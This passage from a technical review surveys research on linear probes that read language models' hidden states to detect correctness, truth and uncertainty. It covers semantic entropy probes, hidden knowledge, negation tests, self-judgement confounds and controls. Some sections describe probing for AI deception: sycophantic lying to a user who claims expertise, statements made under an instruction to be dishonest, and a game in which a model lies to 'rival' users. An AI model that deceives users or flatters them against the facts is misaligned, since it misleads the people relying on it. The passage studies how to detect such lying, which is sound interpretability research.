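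Nothing in the formula refers to truth, so any feature that takes opposite values in the two versions could satisfy it. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the most prominent feature left after the subtraction may not be the model's knowledge. The formula also doesn't determine which end of the scale means "Yes". In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy.

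### Predicting success from the question alone

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues asked whether a probe can predict success before the model starts to answer. They took the hidden state at the last token of the question from six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Instead of fitting a logistic regression, they averaged the hidden states for questions that the model went on to answer correctly (μ₁), averaged those for the questions it got wrong (μ₀), and used the difference as the probe's direction:

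w = μ₁ − μ₀, score = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages. A positive score means that the hidden state lies on the "correct" side. A probe this simple has little room to fit coincidences, and about 160 labeled questions were enough for good results.

They compared it with the confidence that the model stated when asked, and with a classifier that learned from past results which questions the model tends to get wrong. The classifier received only the text of the question, converted into numbers by a separate OpenAI model. The table gives the AUROC on TriviaQA, with training and testing on different questions.

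| Model | Question-text classifier | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.852 | 0.502 | 0.804 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.759 | 0.580 | 0.826 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 0.807 | 0.643 | 0.758 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.790 | 0.619 | 0.735 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.846 | 0.570 | 0.796 |
| Ministral 8B Instruct | 0.789 | 0.515 | 0.734 |

The probe beat stated confidence in every model. But in five of the six, the classifier without access to the model's hidden states did about 5 points better than the probe. Much of what makes a trivia question hard can evidently be detected from the question itself. The probe usually did better than the classifier on other sets of factual questions, but no method got much above 0.60 on grade-school math problems. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take the probe's advantage on new topics as evidence that it detects something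 about the model itself.

Some models answered "I don't know" unprompted, and the probe scored those questions lower than other failures. The researchers suggest that the probe's direction therefore measures confidence. The low scores are partly due to the labels, since the researchers trained the probe to treat "I don't know" as wrong. But the labels don't explain why these questions scored lower than those with other wrong answers, which gives the suggestion some support. In a set of birth-year questions, the highest-scoring correct answers were for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, so the score may partly track how famous a person is.

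A probe on the question also can't distinguish between two answers to it. If the model answers "Canberra" in one run and "Sydney" in another, the probe gives the same score both times. The probe can estimate how likely the model is to succeed but not whether a particular answer is right, which may be why Orgad and colleagues got better results by probing the answer itself.

### Probes for semantic entropy

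Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained probes to predict semantic entropy from one hidden state in a single run, so that new questions would not need repeated sampling. For each training question, they stored a hidden state from the model's most probable answer, then sampled ten more answers at a temperature of 1 and computed their semantic entropy. They divided the questions into high-entropy and low-entropy groups and fitted a logistic regression to predict a question's group from its hidden state.

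These probes predicted whether entropy was high or low with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. They did only slightly worse when they read the hidden state at the end of the question. They predicted wrong answers about as well as correctness probes on familiar datasets and better on unfamiliar ones, but not as well as methods that sample ten answers for each question. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) instead uses a statistical estimate of semantic entropy that needs 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance.

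To check what their probe detected, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B the same trivia questions with and without a passage that contained the answer. The passage raised the model's accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, although its training had included no such passages. Because the questions were the same in both conditions, this is good evidence that the probe responds to something that changes with the model's uncertainty. But on a set of biomedical questions, the probe did suspiciously well even in early layers. Many of these were yes-no questions, which tend to have low entropy because they allow fewer different answers. The researchers concluded that the probe could score well on this set just by recognizing the type of question.

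Training a semantic entropy probe requires no answer key. Its labels describe the model's behavior over repeated runs, much like the targets for the adapter in Nakkiran and colleagues' experiment. If the probe works, the hidden state contains information that predicts how much the model's answers will vary. Like semantic entropy itself, the probe misses errors that the model makes every time.

Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers per question and trained probes to detect different patterns of error. The probes identified questions with many different answers at an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90, but reached only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which the model kept giving the same wrong answer. Users may most need help with these repeated errors, since repeated sampling doesn't expose them either.

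### The claim that models know more than they show

Orgad and colleagues compared their probes with scores from the model's output. On trivia questions with Llama 3 8B Instruct, the probe did slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.83 against 0.79 for the lowest token score in the exact answer and 0.73 for P(True). The gap was larger on Winobias, a set of common-sense questions, where the probe's AUROC was 0.93 and the best output score's was 0.63.

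They then used the probe to choose among 30 sampled answers to the same question. This barely helped when the model was usually right. When the right answer was rare among the samples or had a strong competitor, the probe raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points in some cases. They concluded that a model's hidden states may contain information that identifies the right answer even when the model usually gives a wrong one.

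*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines hidden knowledge using a measure called K. For a single question, K is the share of all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer in which a scoring method ranks the correct one higher, so it works like an AUROC within that question. A model has hidden knowledge if a score from its hidden states gives a higher average K across questions than any score from its output probabilities.

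The researchers tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each model produced 1,000 answers to each question, and the researchers added the correct answer if it wasn't among them. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table shows the scores for Gemma 2 9B.

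| Candidate | Correct | Probability of the answer | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |

Of the eight pairs, the answer's probability ranks three correctly, P(True) ranks five and the probe ranks all eight, so K is 0.375, 0.625 and 1 respectively. But the probe's highest score is below 0.5, so anyone who accepted only answers with a probe score that meant "more likely right than wrong" would have rejected all six answers.

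Averaged over all models and question types, the probe's K was 40% higher in relative terms than that of the best output score. This relative gain ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues compare this to a person who can't recall a word but recognizes it when she hears it.

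They rank answers to the same question because a probe that labels single answers as right or wrong may only be detecting that the model is unsure. A model can be unsure of a wrong answer without knowing the right one, so ranking the correct answer above all the wrong ones is better evidence of knowledge.

The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. The definition of hidden knowledge requires the probe to outperform every possible score computed from the output, but the experiment tested only three. The probe was also trained on labeled answers to other questions, while the output scores were not. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among 1,000 samples raised accuracy modestly, from 21.2% to 23.7%, while choosing the most probable answer gave 22.3%.

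Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, used two probes to look for a gap between the information in a model's hidden states and the answers it gives. One probe predicted the correct option, and the other predicted the option the model would choose. The first was right more often than the model, and the second often predicted the model's choice with more than 90% accuracy. The hidden states therefore carried information about both the correct answer and the answer the model was about to give, even when the two differed.

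### A reply from the model's own logits

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, accept that a model can contain much better information than its answers show, but they argue that most of this information is already in the output logits.

The main test used 600 logic problems, made by applying 30 patterns of proof to 20 topics each. The model read a list of premises and a conclusion, and had to reply YES if the conclusion followed and NO if it didn't. Each problem appeared once with its true conclusion and once with a version that differed by a single change in meaning, usually a switch between positive and negative. Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, answered YES on all 1,200 trials, so its accuracy was exactly 50% and its answers gave no information about whether a conclusion followed.

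A linear probe on the model's hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. The researchers also computed the logit margin, which is the logit of YES minus the logit of NO and requires no training or access to hidden states. Its AUROC was 0.887. The margin was usually higher for valid conclusions, but it never fell below zero, so the model never answered NO. Because the output also distinguished valid from invalid conclusions, the probe result is not clear evidence of hidden knowledge.

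On average, the margin of YES over NO was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, and the best cutoff was about 2.93. Suppose a valid conclusion has a margin of 3.4 and an invalid one has a margin of 2.5. With a cutoff of zero, the model answers YES to both, but with a cutoff of 2.93, it answers YES only to the valid one. If YES and NO are the only options, a margin of 2.93 corresponds to a 95% probability of YES, so this model's YES would be informative only above that probability.

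Villuri and colleagues fitted the cutoff on 29 of the 30 patterns of proof and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each pattern. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81.0%. They got the same result without any labeled trials by setting the cutoff at the median margin, which requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid.

Putting four worked examples in the prompt had much the same effect. Accuracy rose to about 82%, the average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and the order of the trials stayed largely the same (rank correlation 0.79). The examples seem mainly to have shifted the margins, not taught the model to judge proofs. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90.2%, more than any cutoff could.

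The researchers then varied the wording of the question, the two answer words and their order across five models. In 90 combinations with meaningful answer words, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Replacing YES and NO with arbitrary letters caused a different failure. In one version, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03, so it ranked nearly every pair in the wrong order, which no choice of cutoff can correct.

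The next table shows how the results changed with the size of the Qwen3 model.

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free replies | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when only YES or NO is allowed | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUROC of the logit margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy with a fitted cutoff | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

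The largest model's free replies were worse than the 4B model's because 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO. In both larger models, the probe's lead over the margin shrank to about 0.01, though it probably wasn't zero. A probe trained on other proof patterns gave the right verdict on 63.4% of the 82 trials that the 4B model got wrong.

#### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers are no better than chance, Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe to distinguish three cases. If the margin ranks the trials well, the model is miscalibrated, and a new cutoff or a few examples should help. If the probe does well but the margin scores near 0.5, the information is concealed, and an observer needs the hidden states to get it. If both score near 0.5, the information is absent, at least in any form a linear probe can find.

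The logic task was mostly a case of miscalibration. To look for the other cases, the researchers described an ant's moves on a grid and asked the model whether the ant ended up at a given position. Each false position was the true end of another path, so the position alone did not show whether it was false. The 0.6B model again answered YES every time. For paths of four to six moves, the margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so the researchers classed the information as absent. For two or three moves, they scored 0.587 and 0.704. The margin carried little information and the probe noticeably more, so this result comes closest to concealment.

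#### How far the reply reaches

The study shows that comparing a probe with a model's answers can greatly exaggerate how much knowledge is hidden. This applies to the 8.4-point gap that Burns and colleagues found, about half of which they removed with a cutoff. It may also apply to Park, Pyun and Jo's finding, because their probe could learn to correct for a model's preference for a particular option, while the model's own choices still reflected it.

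A shifted threshold is a weaker reply to Orgad and Gekhman, because their measures don't depend on a cutoff. Adding the same amount to every score changes neither the AUROC nor K. A shifted threshold can explain why a model answers worse than its logits would allow, but not why a probe ranks answers better than the logits do. Against that result, Villuri and colleagues have only the small gaps between probes and logits in their own experiments. Those experiments used synthetic tasks in English and models of up to 8 billion parameters, and judging a proof from its premises is different from recalling who made a bus. Both findings could be right, since hidden states may add little to the logits on logic problems and more on obscure facts.

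### The controls that a probe result needs

Villuri and colleagues have a second objection, which applies to most of the earlier studies. When a model writes its own answer, an outsider may be able to tell from the text that the answer is wrong. They asked models to write their own conclusions to the proofs, and two other language models judged the results. For the 4B model, ten simple features of the visible text, such as its length, format and completeness, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe on the hidden states. With more lenient grading, the figures were 0.970 and 0.837.

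The explanation was that these models often failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, which anyone can see in the text. The hidden states may have contained more information than that, but a good AUROC from a probe couldn't show that they did. Short answers to trivia questions probably reveal less, since "Sydney" looks as complete as "Canberra" when the question asks for Australia's capital. How much the objection weakens Orgad and colleagues' results therefore depends on how well a text baseline would score on their data.

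Experiments with probes need a separate baseline for question difficulty. In the same experiment, when tested on unfamiliar material, four features, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, outperformed every probe that read the hidden states before the answer. The question-text classifier in Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' study is another such baseline, and it performed best on the familiar dataset.

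Poor labels can also create a misleading signal. Villuri and colleagues first graded the written conclusions by looking for keywords, which marked 15.7% as correct, whereas the judges accepted only 5.5%. Longer and fuller answers contain more keywords, so a probe trained on the keyword grades could succeed by detecting length. Testing it on new material didn't expose the mistake because that material was labeled the same way.

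Another control is to assign the labels "right" and "wrong" at random, retrain the probe, and repeat this many times. If the probe still scores well on held-out questions, something is wrong with the test. Villuri and colleagues shuffled labels within each pattern of proof, so every pattern kept its share of valid conclusions, and the real result was far outside the range of the shuffled ones (p ≤ 0.001). Shuffling guards against luck and overfitting but not against surface cues. If long answers tend to be right, random labels break that link too, so a probe that relies only on length will still pass this control.

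Each pattern of proof appeared in 20 topics, so a random split would have put versions of the same proof in both the training and the test set. The researchers therefore held out each of the 30 patterns in turn and chose the layer using only the other 29. The probe scored at least 0.90 on every held-out pattern.

The probe might still have been detecting implausible sentences instead of invalid arguments, so the researchers removed the premises, which makes it impossible to judge validity. The AUROC fell only from 0.962 to 0.817, so much of the signal came from the conclusion alone. Without the premises, a probe still reached 0.933 on negated conclusions, but on sentences that used the same words and swapped who did what to whom, it reached only 0.592, compared with 0.915 with the premises. The drop on swapped sentences is the better evidence that the model had compared the conclusion with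 the premises.

### Why decodable information may go unused

Even when a probe passes all these controls, the model may not use the information. The logit margin makes it possible to see exactly how this can happen. At the last layer, the margin is

m = u · h

where u is the difference between the rows of the output matrix for YES and NO. It depends only on the part of h that lies along u. Suppose h has two numbers and u = (1, 0). The hidden states (3, 2) and (3, −2) both have a margin of 3, so the model gives the same answer in both cases. A probe with the weights (0, 1) scores them 2 and −2 and can separate them perfectly. At this last step, the second number makes no difference to the choice between YES and NO, however well it predicts which answer is right.

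In earlier layers, the same information might still affect the answer, because later layers can move it into the direction of u. Later layers can also leave it unused, and a probe's AUROC is the same in either case.

Information can even reach the logits without affecting the answer. In the 0.6B model, the margin was usually higher for valid conclusions, but with sampling turned off, this didn't change any of the 1,200 replies. With sampling at a temperature of 1, the model would sometimes have answered NO, and more often for invalid conclusions. In the 4B model, about half the margins were below zero, so a similar difference usually determined the answer.

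## Tests of whether a probe tracks truth

A probe's AUROC measures how well its scores predict the labels, but it doesn't show which property the scores track. A probe can succeed by detecting anything that correlates with correctness in its training data, such as a statement's wording, its familiarity, or whether the model would judge it true. To distinguish truth from these alternatives, researchers look for statements on which a probe that tracks truth would give different scores from one that tracks an alternative.

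### Negated statements

The simplest way to test whether a probe tracks truth is to add the word "not" to the sentences it classifies. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann tested the kind of classifier that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on true and false sentences, and found that it failed on negated versions of those sentences. The classifier may have learned to detect whether two things belong together. It would then give a high score to both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", because both sentences pair Paris with France.

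Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that whether a probe fails on negated statements depends on its layer. They trained a linear probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", then tested the probes on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". From layer 4 on, the probes separated true from false statements almost perfectly when the statements had no negation. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they ranked almost all the false statements above the true ones. Probes from the middle layers did well on both kinds, even though they were trained without negated statements.

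To explain the change, Poulis and colleagues measured two directions that Bürger and colleagues had described in 2024. True and false statements swap sides along one direction when they contain "not", but keep their sides along the other. At layer 7, the swapping direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation in the hidden states, and the stable one for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and in the middle layers the stable direction accounted for the larger share. Bürger and colleagues had analyzed only layer 12 of this model, where they found that truth occupies two dimensions. Poulis and colleagues suggest that this result captured a transition from the swapping direction to the stable one. A probe at layer 7 and one from the middle layers look equally good on statements without "not" and differ only on negated ones.

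### What wording alone can predict

Marks and Tegmark had reported more encouraging results in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They argued that language models represent the truth of simple statements along a single direction, and found that a probe trained on one set of statements could work on another. Their probe used the difference between the average hidden states of true and false statements. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues later applied a similar probe to questions.

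A probe can also transfer because the same words indicate truth in both sets. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, estimated how much of the published success this could explain by training simple classifiers only on the short sequences of letters and words in each statement. Within most sets, wording helped little. For statements about cities, for instance, the classifiers' accuracy was 0.46, where guessing gives 0.50. But for statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, accuracy was 0.99 and 0.97, so a probe trained and tested within one of those sets shows little about the model.

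The next table compares the wording-only classifiers with the published accuracy of the probes when the training and test sets differed.

| Trained on | Tested on | Wording only | Probe, Llama 2 13B | Probe, Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
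| Cities, plain | Cities, negated | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

Garg normalizes such a score by dividing the probe's gain over wording by the largest possible gain. For the first row, this gives (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94. This is strong evidence that the probes detect more than wording, because the phrasing of number comparisons doesn't help anyone check a Spanish translation.

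The last two rows show how much a probe's performance depends on its training statements. A large first number suggests that a "larger than" statement is true and that a "smaller than" statement is false. Wording classifiers trained on "larger than" statements got every "smaller than" statement wrong, and the probe on the 13B model got almost every one wrong. A probe trained only on plain city statements did worse on negated ones in the larger model (0.37) than in the smaller (0.75). Probes trained on both plain and negated city statements transferred nearly perfectly to negated statements about translations at both model sizes.

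Garg points out that a better text classifier could raise the wording-only scores. The comparison also tests only whether wording, rather than truth, could explain a probe's results. A classifier trained only on the example sentences has no other information about the world, so comparing a probe with it can't show whether the probe tracks truth or just how plausible a statement is to the model.

### Harder statements and unfamiliar wording

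Poulis and colleagues also tested statements that were harder to check but used the same facts about cities, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on these five-city statements separated true from false ones with an AUROC of 0.82, but a probe trained on two-city statements, which don't require real counting, reached only 0.57 on the five-city ones. In arithmetic, probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. The harder statements are also longer, and the researchers say they can't rule out an effect of length.

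The direction that separates true from false statements also depends partly on whether the prompt asks if the statement is correct. When the question "Is the following correct?" came before each statement, the probe directions for simple facts were almost at right angles to those found without it. The question sometimes improved transfer. A probe trained on one-step arithmetic had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the simple facts without the question and 1.0 with it.

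Rewording can weaken the signal even when the facts stay the same. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, changed statements by adding typing errors, translating them into French or Spanish, negating them, or giving them the inverted word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda. They measured how unfamiliar the result was to the model by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

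where pᵢ is the probability of token i and N is the number of tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.25, the perplexity is 4, and if every token has 0.05, it is 20.

For each kind of change, the researchers trained new probes on altered text and tested them on altered text. A low score therefore can't be the result of training on the wrong sort of sentence, as it could in the negation tests. On Azaria and Mitchell's original sentences, two kinds of probe and P(True) each scored an AUROC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. All three scores fell as perplexity rose. P(True) fell fastest, with a standardized slope of −0.64, compared with about −0.45 for the probes. The non-linear probe's score fell most steeply on MMLU, with a slope of −1.76. It also fell on the MMLU questions that the model had answered correctly, so ignorance of the subject doesn't explain the loss.

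Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is shallow and tied to the form in which they learned it. That conclusion seems right for translations and unusual word order, which a competent reader could handle. It is less clear for typing errors, because a person would also be worse at judging a badly garbled sentence.

### One truth direction or several

Some probes transfer almost perfectly and others not at all, which suggests either that models represent truth in many separate ways or that researchers often fail to find the common representation. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that general and specific truth directions exist in the same model. Ying and colleagues built five sets of true and false statements, covering definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained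 on any one set generally worked well on the other four.

The same probes did barely better than chance, with AUROCs of about 0.55, on two datasets in which social context mattered. For the first, the researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then repeated them with an invented biography of a user who claimed expertise and favored a certain answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they labeled the response sycophantic lying. The labels depend on whether the model changed its answer, not on whether the answer was correct, so even a perfect detector of correctness might not do well on them.

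In the second set, true and false statements followed an instruction to pretend to be dishonest. The researchers labeled the true statements as lies because these went against the instruction. On those labels, a probe that tracked literal truth should score near 0 and one that tracked whether the model did as the user expected should score near 1, so a score of about 0.55 fits neither.

A probe trained on all the sets together did well on each one. Ying and colleagues infer that a general direction exists and that training on a single set fails to find it. They also removed several general directions from the hidden states and trained new probes on what was left. Those probes still worked on the kind of statement they were trained on but were close to chance on the others, which is good evidence that specific directions exist as well.

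The evidence for the general direction is weaker. Ying and colleagues trained the joint probe on examples from every set it was tested on, and the hidden states have 8,192 dimensions. In a space that large, a linear probe can combine several specific signals into one direction that works on every set, even if the model computes nothing that corresponds to truth in general. They mention this possibility and warn that a new kind of deception could escape even a broadly trained detector.

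They also found a better way to predict which probes will transfer. Researchers usually compare two probes by the angle between their weights, w and v. But most of the 8,192 dimensions hardly vary, so the weights a probe gives them have almost no effect on its scores. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison by Σ, the covariance of the test data, which records how much the hidden states vary in each direction:

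similarity = wᵀΣv / √(wᵀΣw · vᵀΣv)

This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC across pairs of training and test sets, compared with 56% for the ordinary angle. A wide angle between two truth directions, such as the right angles in the prompt experiment above, is therefore weak evidence that they encode different things.

Post-training also made the directions less similar. Probes trained on four kinds of statement (all but ethics) detected sycophantic answers with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 in the 70B chat version and 0.59 in the 8B chat version.

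### When correctness and self-judgement conflict

Transfer tests can show that a probe reads something general, but that may not be truth. It could instead be the model's judgement of its own answers, which could be just as general and usually agrees with the facts. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, collected cases in which the model's judgement and the facts disagree.

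The experiments tested four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 5,549 math problems and 17,856 questions about which actor played a given film character. Each model answered every question eight times. When a model gave both right and wrong answers to a question, Lu picked one of each at random and asked the model, "Do you believe the answer above is correct?" Lu kept the pair only if both replies were decisive, meaning the probability of "Yes" was at least 0.7 or at most 0.3. Lu took the hidden states from the last token of each answer, before the model received the question about whether it was correct.

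This gives four groups of answers: right and endorsed by the model (A), right but rejected (B), wrong but endorsed (C), and wrong and rejected (D). A probe that tracks correctness should score B above C, while one that tracks the model's judgement of its own answers should score C above B.

With μ for the average hidden state of each group, Lu defines three directions:

W_mix = μ_A − μ_D

W_meta = [(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)] / 2

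W_truth = [(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)] / 2

W_mix compares right answers the model endorses with wrong answers it rejects, so correctness and the model's verdict change together. W_meta compares endorsed with rejected answers, holding correctness fixed. W_truth compares right with wrong answers, holding the verdict fixed. W_mix is the sum of W_meta and W_truth.

The algebra rests on a simple model of the hidden state:

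x = α·o·v_OC + β·s·v_SJ + η·o·s·v_INT + noise

Here o is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and s is 1 if the model endorses the answer and −1 if it rejects it. The directions v_OC and v_SJ go with correctness and self-judgement, and α and β are the sizes of their effects. The third term allows the two to interact, but it cancels out of all three contrasts. Putting in the four averages gives W_meta = 2β·v_SJ and W_truth = 2α·v_OC. On average, W_mix then scores C above B by

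4β²‖v_SJ‖² − 4α²‖v_OC‖²

Suppose correctness has an effect of 1 along the direction (1, 0), self-judgement has an effect of 2 along (0, 1), and the two don't interact. Then W_truth is (2, 0), W_meta is (0, 4) and W_mix is (2, 4).

| Group | Answer | Model's verdict | Average hidden state | Score along W_mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | Endorsed | (1, 2) | 10 |
| B | Right | Rejected | (1, −2) | −6 |
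| C | Wrong | Endorsed | (−1, 2) | 6 |
| D | Wrong | Rejected | (−1, −2) | −10 |

The difference between C and B is 16 − 4 = 12, so the wrong answer the model endorses ranks above the right answer it rejects.

An ordinary test would hardly reveal this. If 100 answers had exactly these scores, with 45 in A, 5 in B, 5 in C and 45 in D, there would be 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The probe would misrank only the 25 pairs of a B answer and a C answer, so its AUROC would be 0.99, even though it fails whenever correctness and self-judgement conflict.

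#### What the conflict cases showed

After the early layers, W_mix usually ranked C above B in Lu's models too. Because W_mix includes self-judgement by design, Lu also fitted a direction using only the right and wrong labels, as most earlier studies had done. This direction also ranked C above B when tested on the other kind of question, in all eight combinations of model and subject, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874.

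Lu then tested W_meta and W_truth separately. The table gives the AUROC of W_meta for predicting self-judgement and of W_truth for predicting correctness, averaged over the middle and later layers. It covers only conflict cases from a subject not used to fit the directions.

| Model | Fitted on | Tested on | W_meta for self-judgement | W_truth for correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Math | Films | 0.750 | 0.300 |
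| Qwen2.5 7B | Films | Math | 0.670 | 0.368 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Math | Films | 0.823 | 0.222 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Films | Math | 0.572 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Math | Films | 0.708 | 0.286 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Films | Math | 0.781 | 0.215 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Math | Films | 0.928 | 0.167 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Films | Math | 0.776 | 0.441 |

In every case, the self-judgement direction worked and the correctness direction ranked answers in the wrong order. The result was the same on MMLU and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, although the confidence intervals for some of those comparisons included 0.5. The difference remained after adjusting for the length and probability of the answers.

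W_truth, the direction meant to isolate correctness, scores below 0.5 rather than near it because it follows self-judgement. In a conflict case, the right answer is always the one the model rejected, so an AUROC of 0.300 for correctness is the same as 0.700 for self-judgement. In Lu's equations, this can happen if the correctness and self-judgement directions overlap. If we change the correctness direction in the example to (0.6, 0.8) and keep everything else the same, W_truth becomes (1.2, 1.6), the average of B becomes (0.6, −1.2) and that of C becomes (−0.6, 1.2). B then scores −1.2 and C scores 1.2, so even W_truth puts them in the wrong order. The same reversal appeared within a single subject, where W_truth predicted correctness above chance only for Llama 3.1 8B on math.

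#### How far the result reaches

Lu's sample contains only questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, and on which it gave decisive verdicts about both the right and the wrong answer. For OLMo on math, 362 of 5,549 questions qualified. Because the questions were selected this way, the results don't show how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use of a probe.

Llama 3.1 8B rejected two in three of the correct film answers in the sample (1,853 of 2,780), while Qwen2.5 7B endorsed most of its wrong math answers. Llama's "No" verdicts may partly reflect a general tendency to reply "No". Lu accepts that the self-judgement direction could reflect how readily a model endorses answers instead of any monitoring of whether they are right.

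The experiments also used only probes built from differences between averages, in models of up to 14 billion parameters. A probe trained with many conflict cases, or a non-linear one, might separate correctness better. Lu does show that a probe trained on correctness labels can transfer to a new subject and still rank answers by the model's verdict when that verdict is wrong.

If a correctness probe mostly detects a forecast of the model's own verdict, its signal is closely tied to something the model later expresses. The signal would then be better evidence of self-access than one that only outsiders can use, but it would help least with errors the model endorses.

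### Errors that resemble knowledge

A model may make some errors by retrieving a stored association, as it does when it answers correctly. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2026), Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether the result is true. Some factual errors have hidden states that resemble those of successful recall. Answering "BMW" to the question about the Volvo B58 may be such an error, since the model could be recalling a real fact about BMW's B58 engine.

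If that is right, a probe should do well when the model is guessing and badly when it has a firm but wrong answer. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested a similar prediction in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They had a model answer each question once using its most probable tokens and 15 more times at a temperature of 0.5. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and had the same meaning.

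In the Qwen2.5 family (3 to 72 billion parameters) and the Llama 3 family (1 to 70 billion), larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors on a set of science questions than smaller ones did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of all errors as models improve.

The researchers then built two test sets for each model, one in which every wrong answer was a self-consistent error and one in which none was. The number of wrong answers was the same in both sets, and so was the number of right answers. The table gives the AUROC on TriviaQA for two of the four models.

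| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, self-consistent | Llama 3.1 8B, inconsistent | Qwen2.5 14B, self-consistent | Qwen2.5 14B, inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| P(True) | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Probe trained on science questions | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

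The collapse of semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition of these errors. The drop in the probes' scores is more informative because the definition did not require it. The drop was larger for the probe trained on other questions, so part of what a probe learns about such errors seems specific to a subject.

Tan and colleagues conclude that a model's own hidden states may not contain enough information to detect these errors, and they got better results by adding hidden states from a second model. But an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.85 is well above chance, so at least some self-consistent errors must differ from knowledge in the hidden states. This fits a milder version of Cheang and colleagues' claim, in which firm errors look more like knowledge than guesses do but can often still be distinguished from it.

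### When truth and the instructed answer coincide

A probe may also track what the prompt asks for instead of truth. Most correctness probes are trained on prompts that call for a correct answer. The true answer is then also the one the model should give, so we can't tell from the labels which of the two the probe has learned.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies this in a game. The system prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. On ally trials, the true bit and the answer the game prescribes are the same label, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. A researcher who uses ally trials to train one probe for each gets the same probe twice.

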